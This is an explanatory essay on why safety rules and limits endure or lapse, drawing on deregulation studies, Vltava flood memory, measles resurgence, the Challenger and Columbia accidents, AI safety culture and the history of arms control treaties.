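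Airline deregulation lasted. New airlines depended on it, and established ones had reorganised their networks and fleets around it, so returning to the old system would have been expensive for both. Congress had also abolished the Civil Aeronautics Board, the agency most likely to bring the old rules back. A 1990 law let power companies trade permits to emit sulphur dioxide, which causes acid rain. Companies that had invested in cutting their emissions likewise stood to lose valuable permits if Congress ended the system.

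Patashnik concluded that reforms tend to last when they break up the coalitions that opposed them and lead people to make investments that depend on the reforms. The tax and farm reforms left the old interest groups largely intact and gave few people a reason to defend the new rules. Dodd-Frank seems to have had the same weakness, because its benefits were spread across the public while banks bore most of the costs.

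The cases are few, and most concern economic efficiency rather than danger. A group's investments also don't protect a policy completely. After the book appeared, court rulings and new regulations made the permit system's permits almost worthless by 2012, although emissions stayed low. Defenders of a rule may also resist improving it. A company that has bought expensive safety equipment has a reason to oppose exemptions for its competitors, but it may also oppose a better standard that would make its equipment obsolete.

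### Appeals to a foreign race

Companies can win more support for weakening rules by arguing that the existing ones help a foreign rival. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (Abiri, 2025) examines this argument in AI policy. In 2025 the US House of Representatives passed a ten-year ban on state regulation of AI, which did not become law. Its supporters warned that without the ban the United States would lose the AI race to China. OpenAI told the US government that the Chinese Communist Party was determined to overtake the United States by 2030.

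Abiri argues that giving up safety rules for speed makes sense only if a lead lasts, rules slow companies down substantially, and getting ahead makes a country safer overall. He disputes all three. The performance gap between American and Chinese AI systems shrank from 9% to 2% in thirteen months, so a lead gained by removing rules might soon disappear, but the dangers would remain. He also argues that clear rules can encourage investment by reducing uncertainty, though much of the research he cites on regulation and innovation concerns environmental rules. He thinks the argument for racing persists because it gives technology companies more freedom and politicians a simple story. If every country accepts it, they all lose protection, an outcome called a multipolar trap.

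The evidence on lasting leads is less decisive than Abiri suggests. If the gap is only 2%, even a short delay could put a country behind. An argument can also be correct when it benefits the people who make it. In Gan's simulation of an AI race, for example, a safety rule that bound only the leading country made a global catastrophe more likely.

The race argument is strongest against rules that cause long delays and bind only one side. It is much weaker against measures that demand little of a company, such as reporting accidents, and it doesn't apply to an agreement that restrains the rival equally. A company that also opposes such measures and agreements is probably more worried about its profits than about the race.

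## Do societies and organisations forget why a safeguard exists?

People can drop a safeguard because they have forgotten its purpose, whereas lobbyists who attack a safety rule usually know what it is for. The better a safeguard works, the less people see of the danger it prevents.

Suppose a disaster has a 1% chance of striking each year without a safeguard, and the safeguard prevents it completely. An official who works for 30 years with the safeguard in place will never see the disaster. If the safeguard were useless, the official would still have a 74% chance of never seeing it. Thirty quiet years are therefore only about 1.35 times as likely with a perfect safeguard as with a useless one, so they give the official very little evidence that the safeguard works.

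Protection can also make people less aware of the danger. Geographers describe a "levee effect", in which people who live behind an embankment take the risk of flooding less seriously than people on an unprotected plain. Similarly, in the evolutionary models of cooperation, the readiness to retaliate declines when cooperation succeeds.

### Floods on the Vltava

The best quantitative evidence on how long societies stay cautious comes from the Czech lands. Fanta, Šálek and Sklenicka (2019), in *How long do floods throughout the millennium remain in the collective memory?*, studied where people founded towns and villages before and after seven extreme floods on the Vltava, the river that runs through Prague. The floods happened between 1118 and 1845, at intervals of 61 to 224 years.

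The main sample contained 1,293 settlements. The researchers dated each one from written records and archaeological finds, and measured its height above the normal water level of the nearest river or stream. They compared settlements founded in the 25 years before a flood with those founded in each of the two 25-year periods after it. A larger sample covered another 50 years.

Fanta and colleagues found that people founded new settlements on higher ground in the first 25 years after a flood. In the next 25 years, people went back to building at about the same height as before, with no significant change after that. The researchers conclude that caution depends on living witnesses and that the passing of knowledge from one generation to the next is a myth.

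The timing fits this explanation, but the researchers measured the heights of settlements and had no direct evidence of what people remembered. People may have remembered the danger and returned anyway, because they needed water every day and a great flood came once in several generations. In later centuries, a growing population also had less safe land to choose from. Fanta and colleagues accept both possibilities.

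It also isn't certain that the floods caused the move uphill. In the rest of the Czech Republic, which served as a control area, new settlements moved uphill even more than they did around the Vltava. This is probably because many of the same floods hit much of central Europe, so the control area can't show what would have happened without them. Among 252 settlements in valleys with mapped flood zones, the share built inside those zones did not differ significantly before and after floods. So the study is fairly good evidence that caution lasted about a generation, but weaker evidence that it ended because people forgot.

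### Measles

Parents who have never seen a case of measles still have to take their children to be vaccinated. Canada eliminated the disease in 1998 and the United States did so in 2000, meaning no strain was spreading within either country for 12 months or more. The Pan American Health Organization (PAHO), the regional arm of the World Health Organization, withdrew Canada's elimination status in November 2025 and did the same for the United States, Mexico and Bolivia on 17 November 2026.

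The American Hospital Association's *U.S. measles cases in 2026 now highest in 35 years* (2026) reports 2,289 confirmed US measles cases in 2025. The 2026 count had reached 5,412 by 12 November. CNA's *US loses measles elimination status after nearly three decades* (2026) reports 13 US deaths over the two years. Across the Americas, PAHO (2026) counted 14,891 cases and 29 deaths in 2025. By mid-November 2026 the region had 58,213 cases, about 4.5 times as many as a year earlier.

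Vaccination has fallen less than these figures might suggest. The Rio Times' *US and Mexico Lose Measles-Free Status* (2026) reports that coverage among American kindergarten children fell from 95.2% in 2019–20 to 92.4% in 2025–26. But the share of children without the vaccine rose by more than half, from 4.8% to 7.6%. PAHO wants at least 95% coverage in every community, and a national average can hide places where coverage is far lower.

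Forgetting probably explains part of the decline, because people seek the vaccine again when they can see the disease. Uptake rose by 55% during a 99-case outbreak in New Mexico in 2025, according to CIDRAP's *As US measles cases top 1,300, report details last year's outbreak* (2026). *Canada loses measles elimination status after three decades* (Ljunggren and Steenhuysen, 2025) reports a similar increase of 50% during an outbreak in Alberta. Health officials were also responding to both outbreaks, so fear of the disease may not explain the whole increase.

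Forgetting also doesn't explain the timing well. By 2019, almost twenty years after the US eliminated measles, few American parents had seen the disease, yet vaccination coverage was still above 95%. It fell during and after the Covid-19 pandemic, when more people came to distrust vaccines. CNA notes that the US health secretary, Robert F. Kennedy Jr., has spread doubts about the measles vaccine for years without scientific evidence. A parent who believes him may still know that measles is dangerous. Some officials also changed their priorities. CIDRAP's *US measles cases soar to 588 so far this year* (2026) reports that the second-ranking official at the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention called losing elimination status the "cost of doing business" and emphasised personal freedom.

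Other people want the vaccine but have trouble getting it. In CNN's *Canada is poised to lose its measles elimination status*, the immunologist Dawn Bowdish says that most Canadian parents still support childhood vaccination, and partly blames pandemic disruption to health care. Of the 29 people who died of measles in the Americas in 2025, 22 were Indigenous, which suggests, but doesn't prove, unequal access to vaccination or treatment. A campaign about the dangers of measles could help people who have forgotten them, but it would do little for families who can't reach a clinic.

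The lapse is reversible. Brazil and Venezuela both lost their elimination status and regained it, but only after years of vaccination and surveillance.

### The Challenger launch decision

People in an organisation can keep detailed records of a danger and still stop treating it as one. The sociologist Diane Vaughan reached this conclusion after studying the loss of the space shuttle *Challenger*, which broke apart 73 seconds after launch on 28 January 1986, killing all seven astronauts. Hot gas had escaped through a joint in one of the booster rockets that rubber O-rings should have sealed.

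Vaughan coined the term normalisation of deviance for this process, in which each departure from a standard that ends safely makes the next one seem more normal. At NASA it happened in several steps:

1. The designers intended that hot gas would never damage the O-rings. On the shuttle's second flight, in 1981, it did. Engineers at NASA and at Morton Thiokol, the company that made the boosters, studied the damage and judged that the seal could survive more of it.
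2. Damage appeared on later flights, and each safe return seemed to confirm their judgment. In practice, the standard changed from no damage to no more damage than the seal could survive.
3. NASA tried to fly more often. The faster schedule shortened training, used up spare parts and drew attention towards immediate problems.
4. The people who knew most about the joint were several levels below those who approved launches. Vaughan called this "structural secrecy", because information got lost between layers of the organisation without anyone having to hide it.
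5. On the evening before the launch, Thiokol's engineers argued in a teleconference that the O-rings might fail in the freezing weather forecast for the morning. They had some evidence that cold made leaks worse, but couldn't prove that the seal would fail. NASA managers challenged them, and Thiokol's managers overruled their own engineers and approved the launch.

The Rogers Commission, which investigated the Challenger accident for the president, found that NASA had made its contractor prove the launch was unsafe, when NASA should have required proof that it was safe. The commission thought the officials who made the final decision would probably have stopped the launch if they had known all the facts.

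*The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development* (Barkett, Graham and colleagues, 2026) contrasts Vaughan's account with the "amoral calculator" model, in which managers knowingly accept a danger because they expect to benefit. Vaughan argues that the managers were competent, followed their procedures and believed the launch was safe. If she is right, punishing the people responsible would not prevent the next accident, because their replacements would inherit the same lowered standard.

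The absence of disaster is weak evidence of safety. If each launch had carried a 4% risk of disaster, NASA would still have had a 38% chance of completing the 24 flights before the *Challenger* disaster without a loss. Barkett and colleagues go further and call it logically invalid to treat the absence of disaster as evidence of safety. This is too strong, since every safe flight is some evidence that the risk isn't enormous.

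Accounts like Vaughan's also have a selection problem. Investigators rarely examine an organisation this closely unless it has had a disaster, so nobody knows how many others tolerate similar departures without one. Barkett and colleagues accept that their cases show how the process works but not how often it ends in failure.

### Columbia

On 1 February 2003, the shuttle *Columbia* broke up as it returned to Earth, and another seven astronauts died. During launch, a piece of insulating foam had come off the external fuel tank and damaged the left wing. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Why The Accident Occurred* (2003) concluded that several practices from the time of *Challenger* "had returned to NASA".

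| | *Challenger*, 1986 | *Columbia*, 2003 |
|---|---|---|
| Departure from the design | Hot gas damaged O-rings | Foam came off the tank and hit the shuttle |
| Why people accepted it | Earlier flights had survived the damage | Earlier flights had survived the strikes |
| Safety staff | Absent from critical discussions | Silent about foam strikes |
| Schedule pressure | A rising number of flights | A fixed date for delivering part of the space station |

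Foam may have come off the space shuttle's external tank on every mission. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board's chapter *History As Cause* (2003) states that foam came off one part of the tank on about 10% of the flights for which there is visible evidence. Vaughan, who wrote most of that chapter according to *Critical Issues in the History of Spaceflight* (2006), argues that such a long series of early warnings gave NASA many opportunities to prevent each accident.

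NASA had made real changes after *Challenger*. It redesigned the joint, grounded the shuttle for 32 months and moved the programme's management to headquarters. It also created a central safety office, but didn't give that office the direct authority over safety that the Rogers Commission had recommended. Each space centre kept its own safety staff, who reported to the centre's director.

Later decisions weakened the reforms further. In the decade before the *Columbia* accident, the shuttle programme lost 40% of its purchasing power. NASA cut its workforce and handed some safety oversight to contractors. Officials delayed safety upgrades because nobody had settled how long the shuttle would keep flying. NASA also tied its launch schedule to building the International Space Station, so every shuttle delay also delayed the station.

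The shuttle flew 87 missions between the two accidents. In September 2001, a senior NASA official testified that the shuttle's risk had fallen by more than a factor of five. The safe flights were limited evidence of this, because even if the risk of a loss had been 1% per flight, NASA would have had a 42% chance of flying all 87 missions without one.

### Lost budgets and changed incentives

This history supports the objection that safeguards described as "forgotten" are often lost for other reasons. NASA's leaders had the Rogers Commission's report, and they chose to keep an ambitious programme on a shrinking budget. AP's *NASA culture at fault* described the agency as "starved for funds", and the Board said the White House and Congress shared responsibility. Better archives won't restore a safeguard that was lost because someone stopped paying for it.

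The banks that campaigned to loosen the rules passed after 2008 had not forgotten the financial crisis either. *Unsafe at any AUC* (Kroll, Smart and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar case at Silicon Valley Bank. The risk department found that rising interest rates would hurt the bank's bonds, then changed the assumptions in its model. The bank collapsed about two and a half years later.

We can distinguish forgetting from other explanations by asking whether a reminder would have been enough. Vaccination increases during outbreaks, which suggests that a reminder sometimes is enough. It wasn't on the eve of the *Challenger* launch, when engineers described the danger directly to the managers who could have recommended a delay. The engineers lacked the authority to overrule them.

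But budget cuts are only part of the explanation. NASA began accepting O-ring damage in 1981, long before the cuts of the 1990s. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board found that people throughout the organisation tolerated foam strikes without sufficient engineering justification, and a full budget would not necessarily have changed that habit. Forgetting and budget cuts also reinforce each other, because a safeguard is easier to cut when nobody can explain why it exists.

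### What preserves memory

Most methods of preserving memory give people frequent small reminders of a rare disaster. One of the oldest is to mark the height of a flood on a wall. *Cascading continental-scale floods across Europe in 1342–1343* describes 16 floods, of which only the Magdalena Flood stayed in public memory. This may be because local authorities and residents in German areas put up many flood marks and plaques after it, but chroniclers also gave it more attention, which may have helped.

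People can remember a disaster and still not prepare for another. According to an essay on the Environment & Society Portal, residents of the Australian city of Townsville remembered a severe flood in 1998 as the Night of Noah, but considered it so exceptional that they saw no need to prepare for another. When a larger flood came in 2019, people who had to be rescued said they had been ready for cyclones and storm surges but had no plan for a long flood.

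Drills give people a way to act on the memory. In a premortem, for instance, a team imagines that its project has failed and lists possible reasons, which lets members voice doubts they might otherwise keep to themselves. Kroll and colleagues also cite research showing that some kinds of team training substantially improve safety, particularly when they help junior staff challenge senior staff. Telling someone to play devil's advocate has little effect, because colleagues can see that the disagreement isn't sincere.

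Aviation uses incident databases and permanent investigators. Pilots and other staff can confidentially report mistakes that did not lead to a crash to the Aviation Safety Reporting System. The independent National Transportation Safety Board investigates crashes. Because its investigators move from one accident to the next, they can recognise a cause that any single airline might meet only once. Flying has become far safer, but aviation adopted these measures alongside better aircraft and training, so it is hard to say how much each contributed. NASA runs the aviation reporting system, yet its shuttle managers still ignored their own warnings.

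The US Navy's SUBSAFE programme offers a clearer comparison. Between 1915 and 1963, the Navy lost 16 submarines to causes other than combat. It then introduced SUBSAFE, which requires strict checks on the parts that keep water out of the hull. The Navy has since lost one more, the USS *Scorpion*, in 1968. According to Kroll and colleagues, it had cut safety-critical work from the *Scorpion*'s overhaul to return the submarine to service sooner. Submarine design also improved, so SUBSAFE doesn't account for the whole difference, but a fall from one loss every three years to one in six decades is hard to explain without it.

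Written records are probably the weakest method if an organisation relies on them alone. They preserve little of the tacit knowledge that weapons designers rely on, and keeping them can become a ritual. Kroll and colleagues warn that a mass of irrelevant documents can be worse than none, and say researchers still need to test whether documentation reduces risk. They think records help when people use them to make decisions, for example by tracing each part of a design to the requirement it serves. An engineer who wants to remove a part can then find out why it is there.

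### How far these lessons have reached AI

Kroll and colleagues argue that AI developers have mostly not learned from earlier disasters. They describe six "unlearned lessons" and how each appears in AI:

- **Poor risk perception:** developers treat good benchmark scores as proof of safety, although the danger depends on how people use a system.
- **Incentives:** companies reward releases and growth, and their safety reviewers can't veto a product.
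- **Permanent rush:** talk of an AI race justifies fast releases with little time to find faults.
- **No bad news:** managers sideline research into harms or send it to lawyers and public relations staff.
- **Safe parts, unsafe systems:** developers add filters to a model and assume that the whole system is now safe.
- **Shifting blame:** companies put a person "in the loop", who then takes the blame for failures that person could not have prevented.

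The article supports these claims with examples and earlier research, not with a survey of AI companies, so it can't show how common the problems are. It also rejects concern about existential risk from future AI as a distraction. That seems a mistake by its own reasoning, since organisations find it hardest to take a disaster seriously when it has never happened.

Barkett and colleagues apply the same history to frontier AI and are more worried about extreme failures. They argue that each release without a catastrophe makes it harder to demand stricter standards for the next one. NASA's engineers departed from a written standard, but AI companies are still developing theirs, so whatever the industry currently does can become the standard, and a gradual decline would be hard to notice. The paper recommends an independent investigator and a confidential reporting system modelled on those in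 aviation. However, it has little evidence from inside the companies, mostly public statements by departing safety researchers.

Technology companies have learned some of these lessons where failure costs them money. Engineers who keep online services running agree in advance how much downtime a service may have, and can delay new features once it exceeds that limit. Managers can usually overrule them, but must then explain the decision in a written review. Engineers also rehearse failures and study real ones without looking for someone to blame. Outages are frequent and drive customers away, so people are unlikely to forget why the limit exists. Kroll and colleagues doubt that companies will bind themselves in this way when safety conflicts with their interests, and think regulators or other outsiders would have to make them.

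## Which limits on dangerous weapons have lasted?

Limits on weapons are harder to keep than submarine safety checks, because a state that breaks a limit may gain an advantage over its rivals. A navy that remembers its accidents has good reason to keep its safety checks, since it gains nothing by losing a submarine. The table compares ten attempts to limit weapons or their use.

| What people tried to limit | How long the limit held | What put pressure on it | What ended or preserved it |
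|---|---|---|---|
| Guns in Japan | About 1615 to the 1850s | Very little until foreign warships arrived | Peace preserved it and a foreign threat ended it |
| Battleships | 1922–1936 | Japan wanted a navy as large as any other | Japan withdrew |
| Possession of nuclear weapons | Never agreed (talks in 1946) | Distrust between the United States and the Soviet Union | Each wanted the other to give something up first |
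| Use of nuclear weapons in war | Since August 1945 | Wars and crises involving nuclear powers | Fear of retaliation, a strong norm and perhaps luck |
| Nuclear tests | Above ground since 1980; underground since 1998, except by North Korea | New weapons and suspicion of secret tests | Rivals can detect most tests from a distance |
| American and Soviet (later Russian) long-range nuclear weapons | 1972–2026, under several agreements | The war in Ukraine and China's growing arsenal | The last treaty expired |
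| Biological weapons | Since 1975 | Secret programmes are easy to hide | The treaty survives without inspections |
| Medium-range missiles based on land | 1988–2019 | A new Russian missile, and Chinese missiles outside the treaty | The United States withdrew |
| Chemical weapons | Since 1997 | Attacks in Syria and poisonings elsewhere | Inspectors confirmed the destruction of declared stocks, but violations continue |
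| Anti-personnel landmines | Since 1999 | Russia's invasion of Ukraine | Five countries bordering Russia left, and most members stayed |

Of these ten limits, five still exist in some form, four have ended, and governments never agreed on one. But a limit can survive without giving much protection. The ban on biological weapons stayed in force while the Soviet Union, one of its founders, built the largest biological weapons programme in history.

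### Guns in Japan

Portuguese traders brought guns to Japan in 1543, and Japanese smiths were soon making them in large numbers. In *Giving Up the Gun* (1979), the American writer Noel Perrin described how Japan later returned to swords. After the Tokugawa family unified the country, the government allowed only licensed smiths to make guns and ordered fewer and fewer from them. Perrin presented this as proof that a society can abandon an advanced weapon, which appealed to readers worried about nuclear war.

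Historians of Japan have disputed much of this account. The government restricted who could make and carry guns but never banned them, and regional lords kept many in their armouries. The historian David Howell found that farmers also owned large numbers, which they used to protect their crops from animals. Japan mostly stopped improving guns for war, and the simplest explanation is that there was hardly any war. After 1615 the Tokugawa had no domestic rival strong enough to challenge them, and they strictly limited contact with foreigners. When American warships arrived in 1853, Japan's rulers quickly began to buy and make modern guns.

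The case therefore shows that people can neglect a weapon for more than two centuries if they have nobody to fight, but it provides little evidence about whether rivals can give up a useful one.

### Battleships between the wars

The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 restrained rivals. Britain, the United States, Japan, France and Italy agreed to build almost no battleships for ten years, and Britain, the United States and Japan later extended the pause to 1936. They also scrapped many existing ships. The treaty let Japan keep three tons of battleships for every five that Britain or the United States could keep.

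The treaty limited the size of cruisers, a smaller type of warship, but not their number. The navies responded by building cruisers of the maximum size. A second treaty, signed in London in 1930, limited how many cruisers the three largest navies could have. By then many Japanese officers saw the 5:3 ratio as an insult and a danger. Japan gave notice in December 1934 that it would leave, and the limits expired two years later.

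The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 ended because Japan no longer wanted the limits and openly left, not because of cheating. Navies could easily check that their rivals weren't building battleships, because a battleship takes years to build in a shipyard where spies and journalists can see it. The treaty saved its members a lot of money for 14 years, but it didn't prevent a cruiser race or another world war.

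The same governments also discussed limits on armies and air forces but agreed on none. Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, think this was because such limits were harder to check. An airliner factory could switch to making bombers, and a country with conscription could expand its army quickly. Only inspectors inside the country could detect preparations for either. Britain refused to admit them, partly because it had let its stocks of war material run dangerously low and didn't want others to find out.

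### Why inspections are hard to accept

Gan's model of an AI pause leaves out the danger that inspections will expose military secrets. Coe and Vaynman argue that this danger is the main reason arms control is rare. Rivals could almost always save money by agreeing to limit their weapons, and an inspector with enough access could almost always catch a cheat. But that access would also show the inspector where a country is weak. Coe and Vaynman call this the transparency-security trade-off.

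Their model has one state that might arm and another that watches it. In each period, a secret effort to arm succeeds with probability *p*. If it fails, the other state detects it with probability *q*. Let *G* be what the arming state gains if it succeeds, compared with being caught, and let *S* be the largest reward the other state can offer for compliance. The arming state loses this reward when it is caught, or when it succeeds and everyone finds out. If we ignore discounting and the cost of arming, the deal holds only if

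[*p* + *q*(1 − *p*)] × *S* ≥ *p* × *G*.

States that can arm faster need closer watching. Suppose *G* is twice as large as *S*. If a secret effort has a 10% chance of success per period, a detection rate of 11% is enough to deter it. The detection rate has to be 25% if the chance of success is 20%, and 43% if it is 30%.

If spies and satellites can reach the required detection rate, the two sides can make a deal without inspections, as states did for battleships. Otherwise the arming state has to admit inspectors, who must not learn so much that the other state would rather attack or start arming itself than keep the deal. Suppose a deal needs a 43% detection rate. If inspections become dangerous only above 60%, the two sides can settle on a rate in between. If they become dangerous above 30%, no level of inspection is acceptable to both.

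In the model, when inspections reveal nothing of military value, a deal is always possible, however tempting it is to cheat, because both sides can agree to enough inspections. This probably makes agreement look easier than it is. Inspectors in the model sometimes miss a violation but never report one that didn't happen, while in practice a false alarm could end an agreement.

Coe and Vaynman's most striking example is Iraq, which had suspended its programmes for nuclear, biological and chemical weapons by 1996 but kept obstructing the inspectors who could have confirmed this. The office that had hidden the weapons programmes also protected Saddam Hussein, and his palaces were large enough to conceal a laboratory. Inspecting the office or the palaces would have helped anyone trying to kill or overthrow him. The United States was trying to have him overthrown, and the CIA had placed agents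 in earlier inspection teams. American officials took Iraq's obstruction as evidence that it had something to hide, and the United States invaded in 2003.

Coe and Vaynman conclude that there would have been no war without the trade-off. This is hard to know, because some American officials wanted to remove Saddam whatever inspectors found. Iraq also planned to restart its programmes after sanctions ended, so a single inspection that found nothing would not have been enough.

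Their comparison of two rounds of talks about medium-range missiles is better evidence. Between 1980 and 1983, the United States proposed inspections of any missile site at any time. The Soviet Union refused, and American officials eventually realised that they couldn't accept such inspections either. In the second round, from 1985 to 1987, the United States asked for permanent access to only one factory. It proposed a sensor that could detect whether a missile leaving the factory was of a banned type without revealing the design of the permitted ones. The two sides then signed the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty.

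The Soviet leadership had changed between the two rounds, while the rivals and the missiles were the same, which rules out many other explanations. Mikhail Gorbachev came to power in 1985, and his government decided that the generals who opposed inspections were mostly hiding waste and incompetence. Jane Vaynman's 2026 book *Enemies in Agreement*, as described by New Books Network, argues that domestic upheaval such as a change of leader can itself make arms control possible. The trade-off is partly a matter of judgment, so a new leader can see it differently even if the weapons haven't changed.

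### Biological and chemical weapons

The Biological Weapons Convention, which opened for signature in 1972, was the first treaty to ban a whole category of weapons, but it has no inspections. The Soviet Union signed it and then greatly expanded its biological weapons programme, partly through a supposedly civilian organisation called Biopreparat. Tens of thousands of people eventually worked on the programme. In 1979, anthrax spores escaped from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people, and the government blamed contaminated meat. Western governments learned the scale of the programme only after a senior scientist defected in 1989, and President Boris Yeltsin admitted in 1992 that it had existed.

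The Soviet programme took more than 15 years to detect, and the treaty could hardly deter a state that expected to hide a programme for that long. Soviet officials also seem to have assumed that the United States was cheating, so they may have seen their own programme as a response.

Other countries later spent years negotiating an inspection system. The United States rejected the draft in 2001, arguing that visits would not catch a determined cheat but would expose the secrets of American companies and biodefence research. Coe and Vaynman's theory predicts almost exactly this. A weapons laboratory can be small and looks much like a vaccine laboratory, so inspectors would need to see a great deal.

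The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, provides for inspections. In 2023 the United States destroyed the last of its chemical weapons, completing the destruction of the more than 70,000 tonnes that members had declared. Chemical stockpiles are much bulkier than biological ones and easier for inspectors to count. *Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe, 2023) argues that limits on a technology are hardest to agree on when inspectors can't easily tell its military uses from its civilian ones and it is widespread in both the armed forces and the economy.

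Inspections have not stopped all violations. Syria joined the Chemical Weapons Convention in 2013, after a sarin attack near Damascus killed hundreds of people, and gave up a large declared stockpile. International investigators later concluded that its air force had since used sarin and chlorine. Britain accused Russia of attempting a murder in Salisbury in 2018 with Novichok, one of a family of nerve agents developed in the Soviet Union. Russia denied it. The convention already banned any poison used as a weapon, but Novichoks were not on its lists of chemicals that members have to declare and open to inspection until members added them in 2019.

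The ban on chemical weapons has been far more successful at destroying stockpiles than at preventing small attacks. Good inspections may be only part of the reason states destroyed their stockpiles. Armies with masks and protective suits can fight through a chemical attack, so states may find chemical weapons easier to give up than missiles.

### Medium-range missiles

The INF Treaty banned American and Soviet land-based missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres. By 1991 the two countries had destroyed nearly 2,700 of them. The treaty's inspections ended in 2001, as it had specified, because the banned missiles were gone. American intelligence officials believe that Russia began secretly developing a new banned missile within a few years. The United States publicly accused Russia of violating the treaty in 2014 and left it in August 2019. Russia denied the charge and made accusations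 of its own.

The sequence suggests that the countries stopped inspecting too soon, although the timing may be a coincidence. Russia also had a growing motive to break the treaty, because China and other neighbours could build missiles that the treaty banned Russia from having. American officials likewise complained that the treaty did not limit China. The treaty was a bargain between the two countries that mattered most in 1987, but by 2019 other countries' missiles had become important too.

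### The end of New START

The same problem helped end the last treaty on long-range nuclear weapons. New START, signed in 2010, limited the United States and Russia to 1,550 deployed warheads each, on no more than 700 missiles and bombers. Inspections stopped in 2020 because of Covid-19. In February 2023, a year after invading Ukraine, Russia suspended its participation but promised to respect the limits. The treaty expired on 5 February 2026. *A half-century of U.S.-Russian arms control ends* (Los Angeles Times, 2026) reports that this left the two largest arsenals without limits for the first time in more than fifty years.

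President Vladimir Putin said Russia couldn't admit American inspectors to its nuclear sites while NATO countries were openly seeking its defeat. The explanation was convenient for Russia, but it also fits the trade-off. Both governments judged the inspections safe in 2010, but they looked much more dangerous to Russia when it was at war with Ukraine and the United States was arming Ukraine. An agreement can therefore lose its inspections in a crisis, when its members most need them.

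Putin offered to respect New START's limits for another year if the United States did too. The Los Angeles Times' *Kremlin says Russia and U.S. agree quick arms talks needed* (2026) reports that President Donald Trump ignored the offer because he wanted a new treaty that included China. Thomas DiNanno, a senior American official, says in Fox News' *No limits, no inspections* (2026) that extending New START would not have benefited the United States, because the treaty did not cover China's build-up or Russia's short-range nuclear weapons.

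This is a reasonable objection to a permanent treaty, but a much weaker reason to refuse one more year of limits. China has more than 600 warheads, while the United States and Russia have more than 5,000 each, so China could expand its arsenal considerably during a one-year extension and still be far behind. The expiry is a lapse because the danger from American and Russian weapons had not shrunk.

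Efforts to replace the expired treaty have been slow. The day after it lapsed, the Kremlin said both sides wanted to start talks quickly. In late September it complained that talks should have begun "yesterday" (DeCamp, 2026, *Kremlin Says US-Russia Arms Control Talks Should Have Started 'Yesterday'*). On 19 November, Trump, Putin and China's leader, Xi Jinping, held their first three-way summit, in Shenzhen. They repeated Ronald Reagan and Gorbachev's 1985 statement that a nuclear war "cannot be won and must never be fought", and promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks. China still insists that the United States and Russia make large cuts before it accepts any limits (Kang, *Trump, Xi, Putin Wrap Up Historic Summit*).

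Mint's *Trump, Xi and Putin revive Reagan-Gorbachev nuclear pledge* notes that the new declaration contains no cuts or timetable, but that the 1985 statement helped prepare the way for the INF Treaty two years later. In Daily Sabah's *Trump, Xi, Putin end historic trilateral with 'peace declaration'*, Daryl Kimball of the Arms Control Association says the summit could at best begin a process leading to sustained negotiations.

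Some critics think such negotiations are mostly a waste of time. NIPP (2026), an American think tank sceptical of arms control, argues that hostile states won't limit the weapons they consider essential to their goals, and that the United States tends to overlook violations to protect the arms control process. The INF Treaty's history partly supports this, since the United States waited five years after accusing Russia of a violation before it withdrew. But under the same treaty, the Soviet Union destroyed more than 1,800 medium-range missiles while inspectors watched. An analysis in War on the Rocks that covers more than American and Russian treaties finds that states have reached arms control agreements in tense periods as well as calm ones.

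### Landmines

The 1997 Ottawa Convention banned anti-personnel landmines, which often kill civilians long after a war ends. More than 160 countries joined and destroyed tens of millions of mines. Russia, China and the United States did not join.

In 2025, Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Finland and Poland gave notice that they were leaving the Ottawa Convention, which bans anti-personnel mines, and all five had left by late February 2026. They argued that they might have to defend themselves against Russia, which was using mines extensively in Ukraine. Ukraine is also a member, but the convention doesn't let a country leave during a war. Ukraine instead announced that it was suspending its obligations, although the convention has no procedure for this.

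Countries withdrew from the mine ban because the threat from Russia had grown and made restraint riskier, not because anyone had learned that mines were less dangerous to civilians than people thought in 1997. The withdrawals are therefore lapses, even if they were the right decision for the countries concerned. The ban was always vulnerable along Russia's border because it bound the countries on one side but not Russia. But the threat didn't fully determine the outcome, since Norway also borders Russia and stayed in.

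### The attempt to control the atom

The earliest attempt to limit nuclear weapons began in 1939, before any existed, when the physicist Leo Szilard asked his colleagues to stop publishing research on nuclear fission. Some journals eventually held papers back. According to Issues in Science and Technology's *Novel Technologies and the Choices We Make*, Soviet physicists noticed that the papers had stopped appearing, took this as confirmation that a bomb was possible, and pressed their government harder to take the matter seriously.

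In June 1946 Bernard Baruch presented a United States proposal to the United Nations that an international authority should own or control all dangerous nuclear activities. The United States would give up its bombs once the system was working, and no country could veto the punishment of a violator. The Soviet Union wanted a ban on the bomb first and controls later, and would not give up its veto. It was already working on a bomb, which it tested in 1949.

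The late political scientist Nathan Sears studied why great powers so often fail to act on threats to all of humanity. According to the tribute *Nathan Sears*, he thought such threats required considering humanity's security as well as that of individual states. He used a theory in which leaders gain support for exceptional measures by persuading others that something threatens their survival. When the threat is to humanity, leaders in several countries have to be persuaded at once.

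*Macrosecuritisation failure and technological lock-in* (2026) builds on this work to explain why nuclear weapons still exist. In 1946 there was no agreement that the bomb threatened humanity's existence. President Harry Truman was only half convinced, and Joseph Stalin seems never to have considered the idea. By the time the danger was obvious, states had built their armed forces and alliances around nuclear weapons, so removing them had become very difficult. Trump said something similar at the Shenzhen summit: "Once you have the nuclear weapons, it's very hard not to have them."

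The article also argues that nuclear weapons stay popular because people believe they make major wars less frequent, even if the wars that do happen would be far worse. Suppose that without nuclear weapons, a major war would start every 50 years on average and kill 50 million people, and that with them, one would start every 200 years and kill 2 billion. Nuclear weapons would then raise average deaths tenfold, from 1 million to 10 million a year. But a leader who expects eight years in office would see the chance of a major war during that time fall from 15% to 4%. Rendall's *Nuclear war as a predictable surprise* calls deterrence a "front-loaded good" because people living now receive most of the benefit and later generations bear much of the expected harm.

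It is less clear that disagreement about the threat caused the failure of 1946. Stalin could have agreed that the bomb threatened humanity and still wanted one, because he was being asked to stop his programme and admit inspectors while the United States kept its weapons and its knowledge of how to make more. In *Obstacles to Macrosecuritization of Global Threats*, Uchaev and Kvartalnov put more blame on the division of the world into sovereign states, which they think inclines policymakers to treat threats to humanity as permanent conditions. *Addressing humanity's failure to establish existential security* (Lewis-Jones, 2025) adds that relying on nuclear weapons has become a routine that gives states a sense of stability, so they are reluctant to give it up.

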